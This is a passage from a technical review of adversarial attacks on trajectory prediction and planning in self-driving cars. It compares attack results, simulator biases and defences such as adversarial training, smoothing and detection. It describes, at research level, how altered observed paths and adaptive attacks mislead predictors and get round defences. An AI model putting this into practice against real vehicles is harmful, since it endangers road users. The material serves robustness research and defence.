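*AdvDO* reports numbers for the planner step from tests of two planners on 150 nuScenes scenes. One planner is rule-based and always keeps to the middle of its lane. The other can leave its lane and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly searches for the best sequence of control inputs over a short horizon.

In the open-loop version, the car made one six-second plan and followed it to the end. In the closed-loop version, it replanned every half second, and the attacker had to mislead six forecasts in a row. The table gives the number of scenes out of 150.

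| Planner and outcome | One plan for six seconds | New plan every half second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, collision | 26 | 12 |
| MPC, collision | 10 | 7 |
| MPC, car leaves the road | 43 | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved the number of failures in two of the three rows. Some of this improvement comes from the car correcting its earlier mistakes, and some probably comes from the attacker's task being harder. The test changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

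The researchers do not report how often the planners fail without an attack. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) introduced the rule-based planner in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. Nobody crashed in the nuScenes recordings, but the planner collided in 4.6% of the unaltered scenes, and in 3.2% even with the best settings for each scene. Its collision rate under AdvDO's closed-loop attack was 8%. The two studies may have used different scenes and settings, but a substantial share of the 12 collisions could have happened without any attack.

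Both versions also replayed the other vehicles' recorded paths, so those vehicles could not react to the ego vehicle. One of AdvDO's illustrated crashes depends on this. The attack makes the ego vehicle stop, and a vehicle behind runs into it. In real traffic, the driver behind might have braked.

### Forecast error and driving quality

Forecast error is a poor guide to how well a car drives, because the planner can ignore or correct a wrong forecast. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained eight predictors on scenes from the traffic simulator SUMMIT. They then let a simulated car drive with each predictor, using two planners. One planner, RVO, chooses a velocity that avoids collisions in the near future. The other, DESPOT, also considers uncertainty and the reactions of other road users. The driving score was the average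 of safety, speed and smoothness, each scaled from 0 to 1. For safety, they counted how often the car came within a metre of someone, because DESPOT rarely caused collisions.

A predictor's average displacement error on recorded scenes did not reliably predict its driving score. With the DESPOT planner, predictors with larger errors tended to score better, although the researchers reject this relationship as statistically unreliable. The error measured while the car was driving predicted the score much better. During driving, unlike in a fixed recording, the ego vehicle's response to a forecast changes what other road users do, and so changes what the predictor has to forecast.

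The researchers attribute 77.0% of the mismatch between forecast error and driving score to this effect for RVO and 70.3% for DESPOT. These percentages can't be read as shares of a whole, because the same calculation attributes another 70% of the RVO mismatch to scoring several forecasts per road user instead of one, for a total of 147%. The reactions of other road users clearly matter, but their exact contribution is uncertain.

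Computing time also affected the scores. When the simulation ran in real time, the constant-velocity model scored 0.753, the highest of the eight models, while HiVT, a much more complex neural network, scored 0.616. When the planner had 30 times as long to compute, the two scored almost the same, at 0.761 and 0.753.

An attack that triples the displacement error may therefore make a car drive much worse or hardly affect its driving. But Tran and colleagues studied predictors' ordinary errors, which point in all directions. An attacker can choose an error that lies across the ego vehicle's path, so forecast error and driving quality may be more closely linked under a directional attack.

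### How simulated road users react

Whether sudden braking ends in a crash depends on the driver behind. Suppose two cars travel at speed v with a gap g between them, and the car in front brakes to a stop. The driver behind reacts after a time r. If b is the deceleration of the car in front and c that of the car behind, and the car in front brakes at least as hard, the two cars avoid a collision if

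g > vr + v²/(2c) − v²/(2b)

If both cars brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and the condition becomes g > vr. At 15 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, the driver behind has 1.3 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 9 metres per second squared and the rear car at 6, the time drops to 0.9 seconds. Many attentive drivers would react in time, but a distracted driver might not.

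The choice of simulator in effect sets r, the following driver's reaction time. A replayed car never reacts, so if a false forecast makes the front car brake at 9 metres per second squared, the replayed car hits it about 2.2 seconds after the braking starts. A real driver might have stopped in time. A rule-based driver that reacts instantly never hits the front car. The same false forecast can therefore produce a crash in every test or in none, depending on the simulator.

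| Simulated road user | Response when the ego vehicle brakes suddenly | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | Keeps to its recorded path | Too many crashes |
| Constant speed | Keeps going at the same speed | Too many crashes |
| Rule-based driver | Brakes or steers by a fixed rule | Too few crashes if the rule assumes full attention |
| Learned traffic model | Does roughly what drivers in the training data did | Uncertain, because it may repeat the predictor's errors |

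Replay has the advantage of using paths that people really drove. It works well while the ego vehicle stays close to its recorded path, but becomes less realistic as the vehicle moves away from it. Replay can also miss crashes because replayed drivers don't react to what happens in the simulation. A real driver who swerves around a braking car, for example, may hit somebody else. If the attacker's path is also fixed in advance, the attacker can't exploit the ego vehicle's mistakes.

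An experiment is easy to repeat when other road users move at a constant speed, like the oncoming car in the left turns that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues studied. Constant speed is most realistic over a second or so, before a driver would have time to respond.

Rule-based road users respond to the ego vehicle, but all in much the same way. For example, the walkers in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* all follow the ORCA avoidance rule. Real drivers differ in attention and willingness to give way. A rule that includes delays and mistakes would reduce the bias from this uniformity, but someone would have to measure how common they are.

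### A learned traffic model

Rempe and colleagues simulated traffic with a neural network trained on nuScenes. The network takes a map and two seconds of past movement, and generates the next six seconds of movement for every road user in the scene. A short list of numbers zᵢ encodes how road user i will drive. The network also assigns zᵢ a probability p(zᵢ), which is high for ordinary driving.

The attack leaves the observed past unchanged and searches for values of z that make somebody drive into the ego vehicle. It minimises

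L = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ ‖yᵢₜ − Eₜ‖² − (1/N) Σᵢ γᵢ ln p(zᵢ)

Here yᵢₜ is the position of road user i at step t, Eₜ is an estimate of the ego vehicle's position, and N is the number of other road users. Two further terms keep the scene close to the recording and discourage the others from colliding with each other or leaving the road. The weights δᵢₜ add up to 1 and are largest for the closest approach, much like S-ATTack's soft attention. The other weight is

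γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ

The plausibility term hardly applies to the road user most likely to hit the ego vehicle, because its weight for that road user is close to zero. The researchers needed this exception because the training data contained no collisions, and a strong plausibility term made collisions hard to produce.

The researchers tested a replayed ego vehicle and one that used the rule-based planner, which replanned five times a second. To check whether a collision was avoidable, they kept the attacker's path fixed and searched for another path for the ego vehicle.

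| Ego vehicle | Collisions in unaltered scenes | Collisions under attack | Share of those that were avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 0% | 43.7% | 82.4% |
| Rule-based planner | 1.2% | 27.4% | 86.8% |

The comparison suggests that a car's ability to react matters a lot. The replayed ego vehicle was much more likely to collide when another car cut in front of it. But "avoidable" here may include collisions that a driver could not avoid, because the search for an escape route used the attacker's future path, which a driver would not know.

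In this experiment, the attacker drives into the ego vehicle's path, whereas attacks on trajectory prediction mislead the predictor with an altered past trajectory. The rule-based planner also makes its own forecasts from the lane map, without a learned predictor. The results therefore don't show how often false forecasts lead to crashes.

The learned model still produced more plausible driving than a simpler method that directly adjusted the attacking car's acceleration. In attacks on the replayed ego vehicle, the attacker's average acceleration was 0.98 metres per second squared with the learned model and 2.00 with the simpler method. However, the attacker left the drivable area in 10.8% of the learned model's scenes. *AdvDO* also shows one of the learned model's attackers driving in the wrong lane to reach the ego vehicle. *AdvDO* argues that this is a basic limitation of generative models,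 because their training data contain almost no dangerous driving.

A learned traffic model is itself a trajectory predictor, so it may make the same mistakes as the predictor it is used to test. Rempe and colleagues trained theirs on nuScenes, the dataset that AdvDO used for AgentFormer and Trajectron++. If nuScenes contains too few near misses for a predictor to learn how drivers respond to them, the simulated drivers may not respond properly either. The test would then count a forecast in which nobody brakes as correct, because nobody brakes in the simulation. Rempe and colleagues reduced this risk by penalising collisions during training. A simulator based on different recordings, especially of near misses, would be a more independent test.

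### Emergency braking and human drivers

Real cars also have protections that most attack studies leave out. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in a simulator that included automatic emergency braking, collision warnings and a driver who could intervene. The attack altered the camera images of a car whose cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, to try to make the car accelerate into that vehicle.

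These protections stopped every attack that used random changes or a standard gradient method. The researchers' own method, which selected when to attack and adapted the images as the car drove, still succeeded in 82.6% of cases. Without the protections, it had succeeded every time in four high-risk situations.

The 82.6% figure doesn't apply to attacks on trajectory prediction. Emergency braking relies partly on the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead, which Zhou and colleagues corrupted. An attacker who drives a misleading path leaves the current distance correct, so emergency braking should still work when a collision is close. It would help most when the attack hides a real lane change. When a false forecast makes the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily, the danger is a rear-end collision, which the car behind would have to prevent.

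### Finding weaknesses without estimating risk

Simulation can still reveal faults even if it can't show how often they would cause crashes. The overall risk is a sum over all the situations s that a car might meet:

risk = Σₛ P(s) × P(crash | s)

An attack searches for situations in which the model is likely to fail. It doesn't measure how often those situations occur or how many people would try to create them. A planner that crashes in a quarter of the attacked scenes might therefore crash extremely rarely on the road, though engineers can still learn from the failures.

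Rempe and colleagues did this with their rule-based planner. Many of the generated crashes were head-on or from behind. Because the planner could not leave its lane, no choice of settings avoided most of them. The researchers already knew about this limitation, but the example shows how a cluster of similar crashes can point to a missing ability, even if such crashes are not common in real traffic.

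They also used the generated scenes to tune the planner's settings. On held-out scenes, the collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in difficult scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones, so engineers who tuned a planner only on attacks could make everyday driving worse without noticing. The researchers then gave the planner separate settings for dangerous situations and trained a network to decide when to use them. With this change, the collision rate was 54.3% in difficult scenes and stayed at the original 4.6% in ordinary ones.

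Simulator biases can also be useful when their direction is known. A researcher could run the same false forecast once with replayed traffic, which never reacts, and once with attentive rule-based drivers, who react promptly. If the ego vehicle causes a crash even among attentive drivers, the planner probably has a serious fault. If its sudden braking causes no rear-end crash even in replayed traffic, that danger is probably small. Where the two simulations disagree, the outcome depends on human reaction times, which researchers can measure separately.

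## Which defences work, and do they teach collision avoidance?

Several defences make predictors harder to mislead, but there is little evidence that they teach collision avoidance. When Saadatnejad and colleagues retrained directional pooling on paths altered by S-ATTack, its predicted collision rate under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.7%. On unaltered paths, the rate fell only from 7.3% to 6.5%. A predictor can resist an attack just by responding less to small movements, which does not stop two forecast paths from colliding.

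A useful defence also has to withstand an attacker who knows about it. Yan and Yin call attacks designed to get round a particular defence "adaptive". A test without an adaptive attack shows only how the defence performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

### Retraining on S-ATTack's examples

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. If θ stands for the network's weights, the aim is

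minimise over θ: Σ max L(f(X + R), Z), with every ‖Rₕ‖ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the training scenes. For each scene, the attack finds the perturbation R that most increases the loss L for the current network. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered scene. Saadatnejad and colleagues used a lighter version called fine-tuning, in which they continued training an already trained network on a mixture of original scenes and scenes altered by S-ATTack, with each point moved by at most 3 centimetres. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy with random noise.

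| Version of directional pooling | ADE / FDE (metres) | Collision rate, no attack | Collision rate, 3 cm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 / 1.23 | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 0.57 / 1.23 | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| Fine-tuned with S-ATTack | 0.60 / 1.28 | 6.5% | 14.7% |

The control rules out the explanation that any extra training on shifted paths would have helped. The researchers conclude that training on S-ATTack's examples improves the network's social understanding but slightly reduces its accuracy. On ordinary data, the evidence for this improvement is a drop of 0.8 percentage points in the collision rate, or about one in nine of the collisions that the original network forecast. The researchers don't report how much the results varied across repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of the drop.

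The larger improvement under attack could mean that the network learned to avoid collisions, or only that it learned to ignore the attacker's changes. If an attacker shifts a walker's last position 3 centimetres towards a neighbour, the network can follow the new heading and predict that the walker steps round the neighbour, or it can ignore the shift and forecast the original path. Adversarial training usually uses the recorded future as its target. If it did here, it rewarded ignoring the shift, because the recorded future followed the original path. Head-on encounters like the ones the researchers staged for Social-LSTM would help to separate the two explanations, since those scenes contain no misleading shift to ignore.

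### Smoothing the observed path

A defence that takes less computation is to smooth the observed path before the predictor receives it. Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a fourth-order polynomial to each coordinate. Each curve has five coefficients, too few to fit nine arbitrary points exactly, so smoothing removes sharp zigzags. Against the full 20-centimetre attack, smoothing lowered directional pooling's collision rate from 88.0% to 61.6%.

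They then adapted the attack to the defence by smoothing the perturbation after every round of the search. The rate rose to 72.0%, so the adaptive attack undid about two fifths of the gain from smoothing. It did not return to 88.0% because the attack could use only smooth perturbations. These figures cannot be used to assess the second goal, as the researchers do not give the collision rate for smoothed paths without an attack.

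A better filter might defend better. Bahari and colleagues added 0.24 metres of random noise to pedestrians' paths and measured how much remained after filtering. A fourth-order polynomial left 0.22 metres, a moving average left 0.18, and a Wiener filter, which estimates the signal from its statistics, left 0.16. But random noise is easier to filter out than a smooth perturbation that an attacker has chosen.

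### Augmentation and detection for vehicles

Zhang and colleagues noticed that acceleration changed unusually often along their altered vehicle paths, and they based their defences on this. They added random perturbations to some of the training paths, within the attack's limits on motion, as a form of data augmentation. They rejected full adversarial training because it took too much computation and was too specific to one attack goal. They also smoothed paths, either during both training and use or only during use.

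They tested the defences on Apolloscape and assumed the attacker knew about the smoothing and computed gradients through it. The percentages are averages over their six measures of forecast error.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on ordinary paths |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing, with retraining | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only the paths that a detector flags | −12% | +6% |

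The attack more than triples the average displacement error on this dataset, so most of the added error remains after a reduction of a quarter. In the false lane change described earlier, retraining cut the average leftward error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres, and the braking that Baidu Apollo's planner would have ordered fell from 12 to 6 metres per second squared. That is a gain in safety, but the forecast still crossed the ego vehicle's path, which means the model still predicted that the other driver would swerve into a car alongside.

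The detector in the last row flags a path if its acceleration varies by more than a threshold. This simple rule worked better than a trained classifier, catching 88% of the altered paths, but it also flagged 27% of the normal ones because ordinary drivers sometimes brake and accelerate in the same way. If one path in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every attack it caught. False alarms do little harm if they only trigger some smoothing, but a car could not brake or hand over control each time. An attacker could also design the path to stay under the threshold. AdvDO and the later attacks on acceleration and steering already produce much gentler driving.

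Learned detectors may recognise subtler patterns. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (2023) tests whether a detector also recognises a kind of attack it was not trained on, using one kind that pushes the forecast sideways and another that increases its average error. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues cite an unsupervised detector published by Fan and colleagues in 2024 as a way for a self-driving car to avoid being misled. A detector does not change the predictor, so it cannot lower the collision rate on ordinary data.

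### Adversarial training for vehicle predictors

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, took up the option that Zhang and colleagues had rejected. They found that plain adversarial training works badly on predictors that output random samples. The randomness makes the gradient noisy, so the attack inside the training loop is weak and the network learns little from it. Their method, RobustTraj, replaces the random draw with its most likely value while it computes the attack. It then trains the network on

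L(X + R, Z) + L(X, Z) + β‖h(X + R) − h(X)‖

The first term is the loss on the altered scene, and the second is the loss on the original one, which keeps the network accurate on ordinary data. The third term, where h is the network's internal summary of the past and β is 0.1, penalises the network if the perturbation changes that summary. The researchers also added training scenes they generated with a vehicle model.

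They compared RobustTraj with the earlier defences on nuScenes. The table gives AgentFormer's average displacement error in metres, for the best of five forecasts.

| Training or defence | No attack | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Augmentation and smoothing | 2.17 | 4.14 | 6.62 |
| Detection, then smoothing | 2.08 | 4.45 | 7.59 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
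| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

The first column refers to the versions prepared for the 0.5-metre limit, and those for the 1-metre limit differ by at most 0.05 metres. RobustTraj is clearly the best of these defences. It removes 46% of the error under the weaker attack and two thirds under the stronger one, while error on ordinary data rises by only 3%. In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, RobustTraj's better attack accounts for nearly all of the added robustness at the 0.5-metre limit, and its other parts mostly restore accuracy on ordinary data.

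In a closed-loop test, the attack caused the simulated car to collide 10 times when its planner used the ordinary AgentFormer and not at all when it used the retrained one. The collisions fell because the car received better forecasts. The study does not measure how often the paths forecast for different road users collide, so it does not show whether the network learned anything about avoidance.

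RobustTraj's third term also directly rewards insensitivity to shifts in the observed positions. That is right for measurement noise, but a car that has really moved a metre to one side may be about to change lanes. The error hardly grows when the attack's limit rises from 0.5 metres to 1 metre, which would fit a network that has learned to discount such movements. The attack moved positions freely and the test scored predictions against the original future, so it could not penalise a predictor for ignoring a real change of course. *AdvDO* also reports that adversarial training mitigates its attack, which is restricted to drivable trajectories.

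A predictor trained against one attack may fail against another. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, tried to prevent this by giving some of the network's internal numbers a fixed meaning. One number represents time headway, the time between the car ahead and the target agent passing the same point. Three others indicate whether the target agent is going straight, left or right. During training, the network has to keep these values correct even when the attack alters the path.

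They tested the method on the predictor LaneGCN with a 1-metre limit. They trained the network only on attacks that increase the average error, then attacked it with perturbations that push the forecast forwards. The forward error was 1.45 metres, compared with 2.66 for standard adversarial training and over 3.5 without any defence. Training on sideways attacks instead protected less well, leaving a forward error of 2.52 metres.

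Jiao and colleagues report that the defence reduced error under attack by 32% to 73% overall, though by only 26% in one of their tests on Apolloscape. Accuracy on ordinary scenes fell more than with RobustTraj, with error rising from 1.43 to 1.75 metres on Argoverse 1 and from 0.79 to 1.20 metres on Argoverse 2. Mixing ordinary and altered scenes in training recovered part of this loss but made the model somewhat less robust. Time headway describes how drivers keep their distance, so this defence comes closer than the others to teaching an interaction, but the researchers measured only forecast errors when they tested it.

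### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no adversarial examples. It runs the predictor on many noisy copies of the observed path and averages the forecasts:

g(X) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(X + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues used N = 20 copies. A perturbation that works only at one precise position loses much of its effect when the predictor averages over nearby positions.

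They compared two kinds of noise. Position noise shifts every observed point independently, which produces zigzags that no car could drive. Control noise changes the acceleration and steering instead, and a vehicle model then computes the path. To make the two comparable, they chose the noise in the acceleration as

σₐ = σ√3 / (√H³ Δt²)

where H is the number of observed positions and Δt the time between them. Random accelerations add up along the path, and this choice makes the resulting error in position at the end roughly σ. With twelve positions a tenth of a second apart, a σ of 0.25 metres corresponds to an acceleration of about 1 metre per second squared.

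The table gives the average displacement error in metres under the drivable attack described earlier, with σ = 0.25 metres throughout.

| Predictor and data | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Position noise | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Control noise, retrained | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
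| Trajectron++, left turns | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | Position noise | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Control noise | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| ADAPT, left turns | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| ADAPT, left turns | Control noise | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |

On roundabouts, where smoothing had its best result as a defence, it more than tripled Trajectron++'s error on forecasts that weren't attacked, from 0.116 to 0.376 metres. By these figures, smoothing would lower the average error only if more than about one forecast in 18 were under a 0.25-metre attack. The body of the paper acknowledges this loss of accuracy, but the abstract says that smoothing improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings". That is true of ADAPT and of Trajectron++ on left turns,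 where smoothing barely helped against the attack.

The fall from 4.989 to 0.487 metres also required retraining Trajectron++ with noise, so it combines smoothing with a form of data augmentation. Without retraining, the best result was 1.405 metres. Position noise with a σ of 1 metre raised ADAPT's ordinary error on left turns from 1.169 to 6.576 metres, so engineers would have to tune the noise for each predictor, using data similar to what the car will encounter.

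### Which model did the attacker target?

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues never state that they computed the attack through the smoothed predictor. They describe an attack that uses the gradient of a loss for the prediction model, without averaging over noisy copies. Some results suggest they attacked only the base model. With position noise of 1 metre, ADAPT's error on left turns fell as the attacker's limit grew, from 6.576 metres without an attack to 6.210, 5.996 and 5.716.

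An attack aimed at the smoothed predictor should not produce smaller errors as the perturbation limit grows. The attacker can always leave the path unchanged, and a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst error cannot fall. A poor search or the scatter from averaging only 20 random copies could still lower the measured error, but a drop of almost 0.9 metres is hard to explain that way.

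If the attack did target the base model, the table shows how well smoothing protects against an attacker who is unaware of it. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over noisy copies, using

∇L(g(X + R)) in place of ∇L(f(X + R))

This test takes about 20 times as much computing but needs no new ideas. An adaptive attack removed a good part of the polynomial filter's benefit, and randomized smoothing might lose more or less than that. Until somebody runs the test, 0.487 metres is best read as a lower bound on the defence's error under a 0.25-metre attack.

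### Guarantees against any attack

The bound that Bahari and colleagues calculated from the median of noisy forecasts avoids the problem, because it holds however the attacker chooses the perturbation. Let q(p) be the value that a fraction p of the noisy forecasts fall below, for one coordinate at one future step. If the whole perturbation is no larger than r, the smoothed forecast must satisfy

q(Φ(−r/σ)) ≤ g(X + R) ≤ q(Φ(r/σ))

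where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When σ equals r, the forecast stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles. When σ is twice r, it stays between the 31st and 69th. More noise therefore gives a tighter guarantee but a less accurate forecast. With only 100 noisy copies, the percentiles are themselves estimates.

Accuracy fell only slightly for a perturbation of up to 10 centimetres in total. The final displacement error rose from 1.14 to 1.23 metres for directional pooling, from 1.14 to 1.17 for AutoBot and from 1.12 to 1.14 for EqMotion. Filtering out some of the noise before prediction tightened the bounds considerably, and Bahari and colleagues use a learned denoiser for this in the version published in 2025. The method takes less than a tenth of a second per forecast on one graphics card, which is fast enough for a moving car.

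Smoothing barely changed the rate of ordinary collisions, however. Collisions with the neighbours' recorded paths fell from 9.4% to 9.0% for directional pooling, but rose from 8.8% to 9.3% for AutoBot and from 10.1% to 10.6% for EqMotion. This is expected, because the guarantee limits how far a forecast can move, and a stable forecast can still run straight through a neighbour. Averaging could even cause collisions, since the mean of passing on the left and passing on the right is a path straight ahead.

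TrajRS, the method of Zhang, Jin and colleagues, certifies a different property. It estimates the probability p that the best forecast from a noisy input stays within 2 metres of the recorded future, and guarantees that this remains more likely than not for any perturbation smaller than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.4 metres and p = 0.84, for example, r is about 0.4 metres. The calculation needs the recorded future, so engineers can use it to test a predictor, but a car can't use it on the road. A 2-metre margin is also wide enough to contain many collisions.

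### Building avoidance into the predictor

The defences so far try to stop a change in the input from reaching the output. Saadatnejad and colleagues recommend another approach, which is to combine neural networks with physics-based models. In a simple hybrid, the network supplies the acceleration aᵢ that person i would choose, and a fixed rule adds repulsion from everyone else:

total acceleration = aᵢ + Σⱼ ρ(‖Yⁱ − Yʲ‖) uᵢⱼ

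Here uᵢⱼ is the unit vector pointing from person j to person i, and ρ is a function that increases as they get closer. The repulsion depends on the forecast positions, so it still works when an attacker has altered the observed past. A hybrid is therefore one of the few designs that could both resist attacks and avoid collisions. The social force model's low collision rate on S-ATTack's transferred paths is consistent with this.

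The strength of the repulsion is hard to set. If it is too weak, an attacker can make the network's own term overpower it, but if it is too strong, it pushes apart friends walking side by side and makes the forecasts less accurate. The hybrids with social-force terms described earlier did forecast fewer collisions in crowds denser than their training data, though that test involved no attack.

A built-in rule also makes the collision rate a less informative measure. A programmer could make any predictor move two forecasts apart whenever they came within 0.2 metres. S-ATTack's success rate would drop to zero, but the forecasts would be no better at showing who steps aside or when. Tests of a hybrid therefore need to report both the collision rate and accuracy in scenes where people interact.

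Collision penalties change the training loss but not the architecture. The imminent-collision penalty described earlier reduced collisions on ordinary data more than training on S-ATTack's examples did.

Not every loss that concerns collisions teaches avoidance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Conflict-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Trajectory Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Traffic*, multiply the usual loss by 1 + w, where

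w = s × S(τ̂ − τ)

Here τ̂ and τ are the times to collision implied by the forecast and by the recording, S is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and s is close to 1 when a collision is near. Errors therefore count most when the forecast makes a dangerous situation look safer than it was. The full method, which also filters out neighbours that pose no conflict, lowered the average displacement error by 2.3% on Waymo's driving data.

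To measure safety, they report an "Alert Rate", the share of road-user pairs whose forecast time to collision is shorter than the recorded one. A predictor that forecast a crash for every pair would get a perfect score, though a planner may well benefit from early warnings. The measure also barely separates the older predictors. A network that ignores neighbouring road users scored 0.49, Social-GAN 0.50 and Social-LSTM 0.51, all close to chance.

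Filters such as the information bottleneck and causal attention gating affect which neighbours a predictor uses, but don't require it to avoid them. Joint prediction comes closer to doing so, but the 2025 comparison by Konstantinidis and colleagues showed that the most accurate joint model need not have the fewest collisions. AutoBot, which also forecasts people jointly, had about the same collision rate as directional pooling in the tests by Bahari and colleagues. However, those tests compared forecasts with recorded paths, whereas joint prediction mainly helps keep forecasts consistent with each other.
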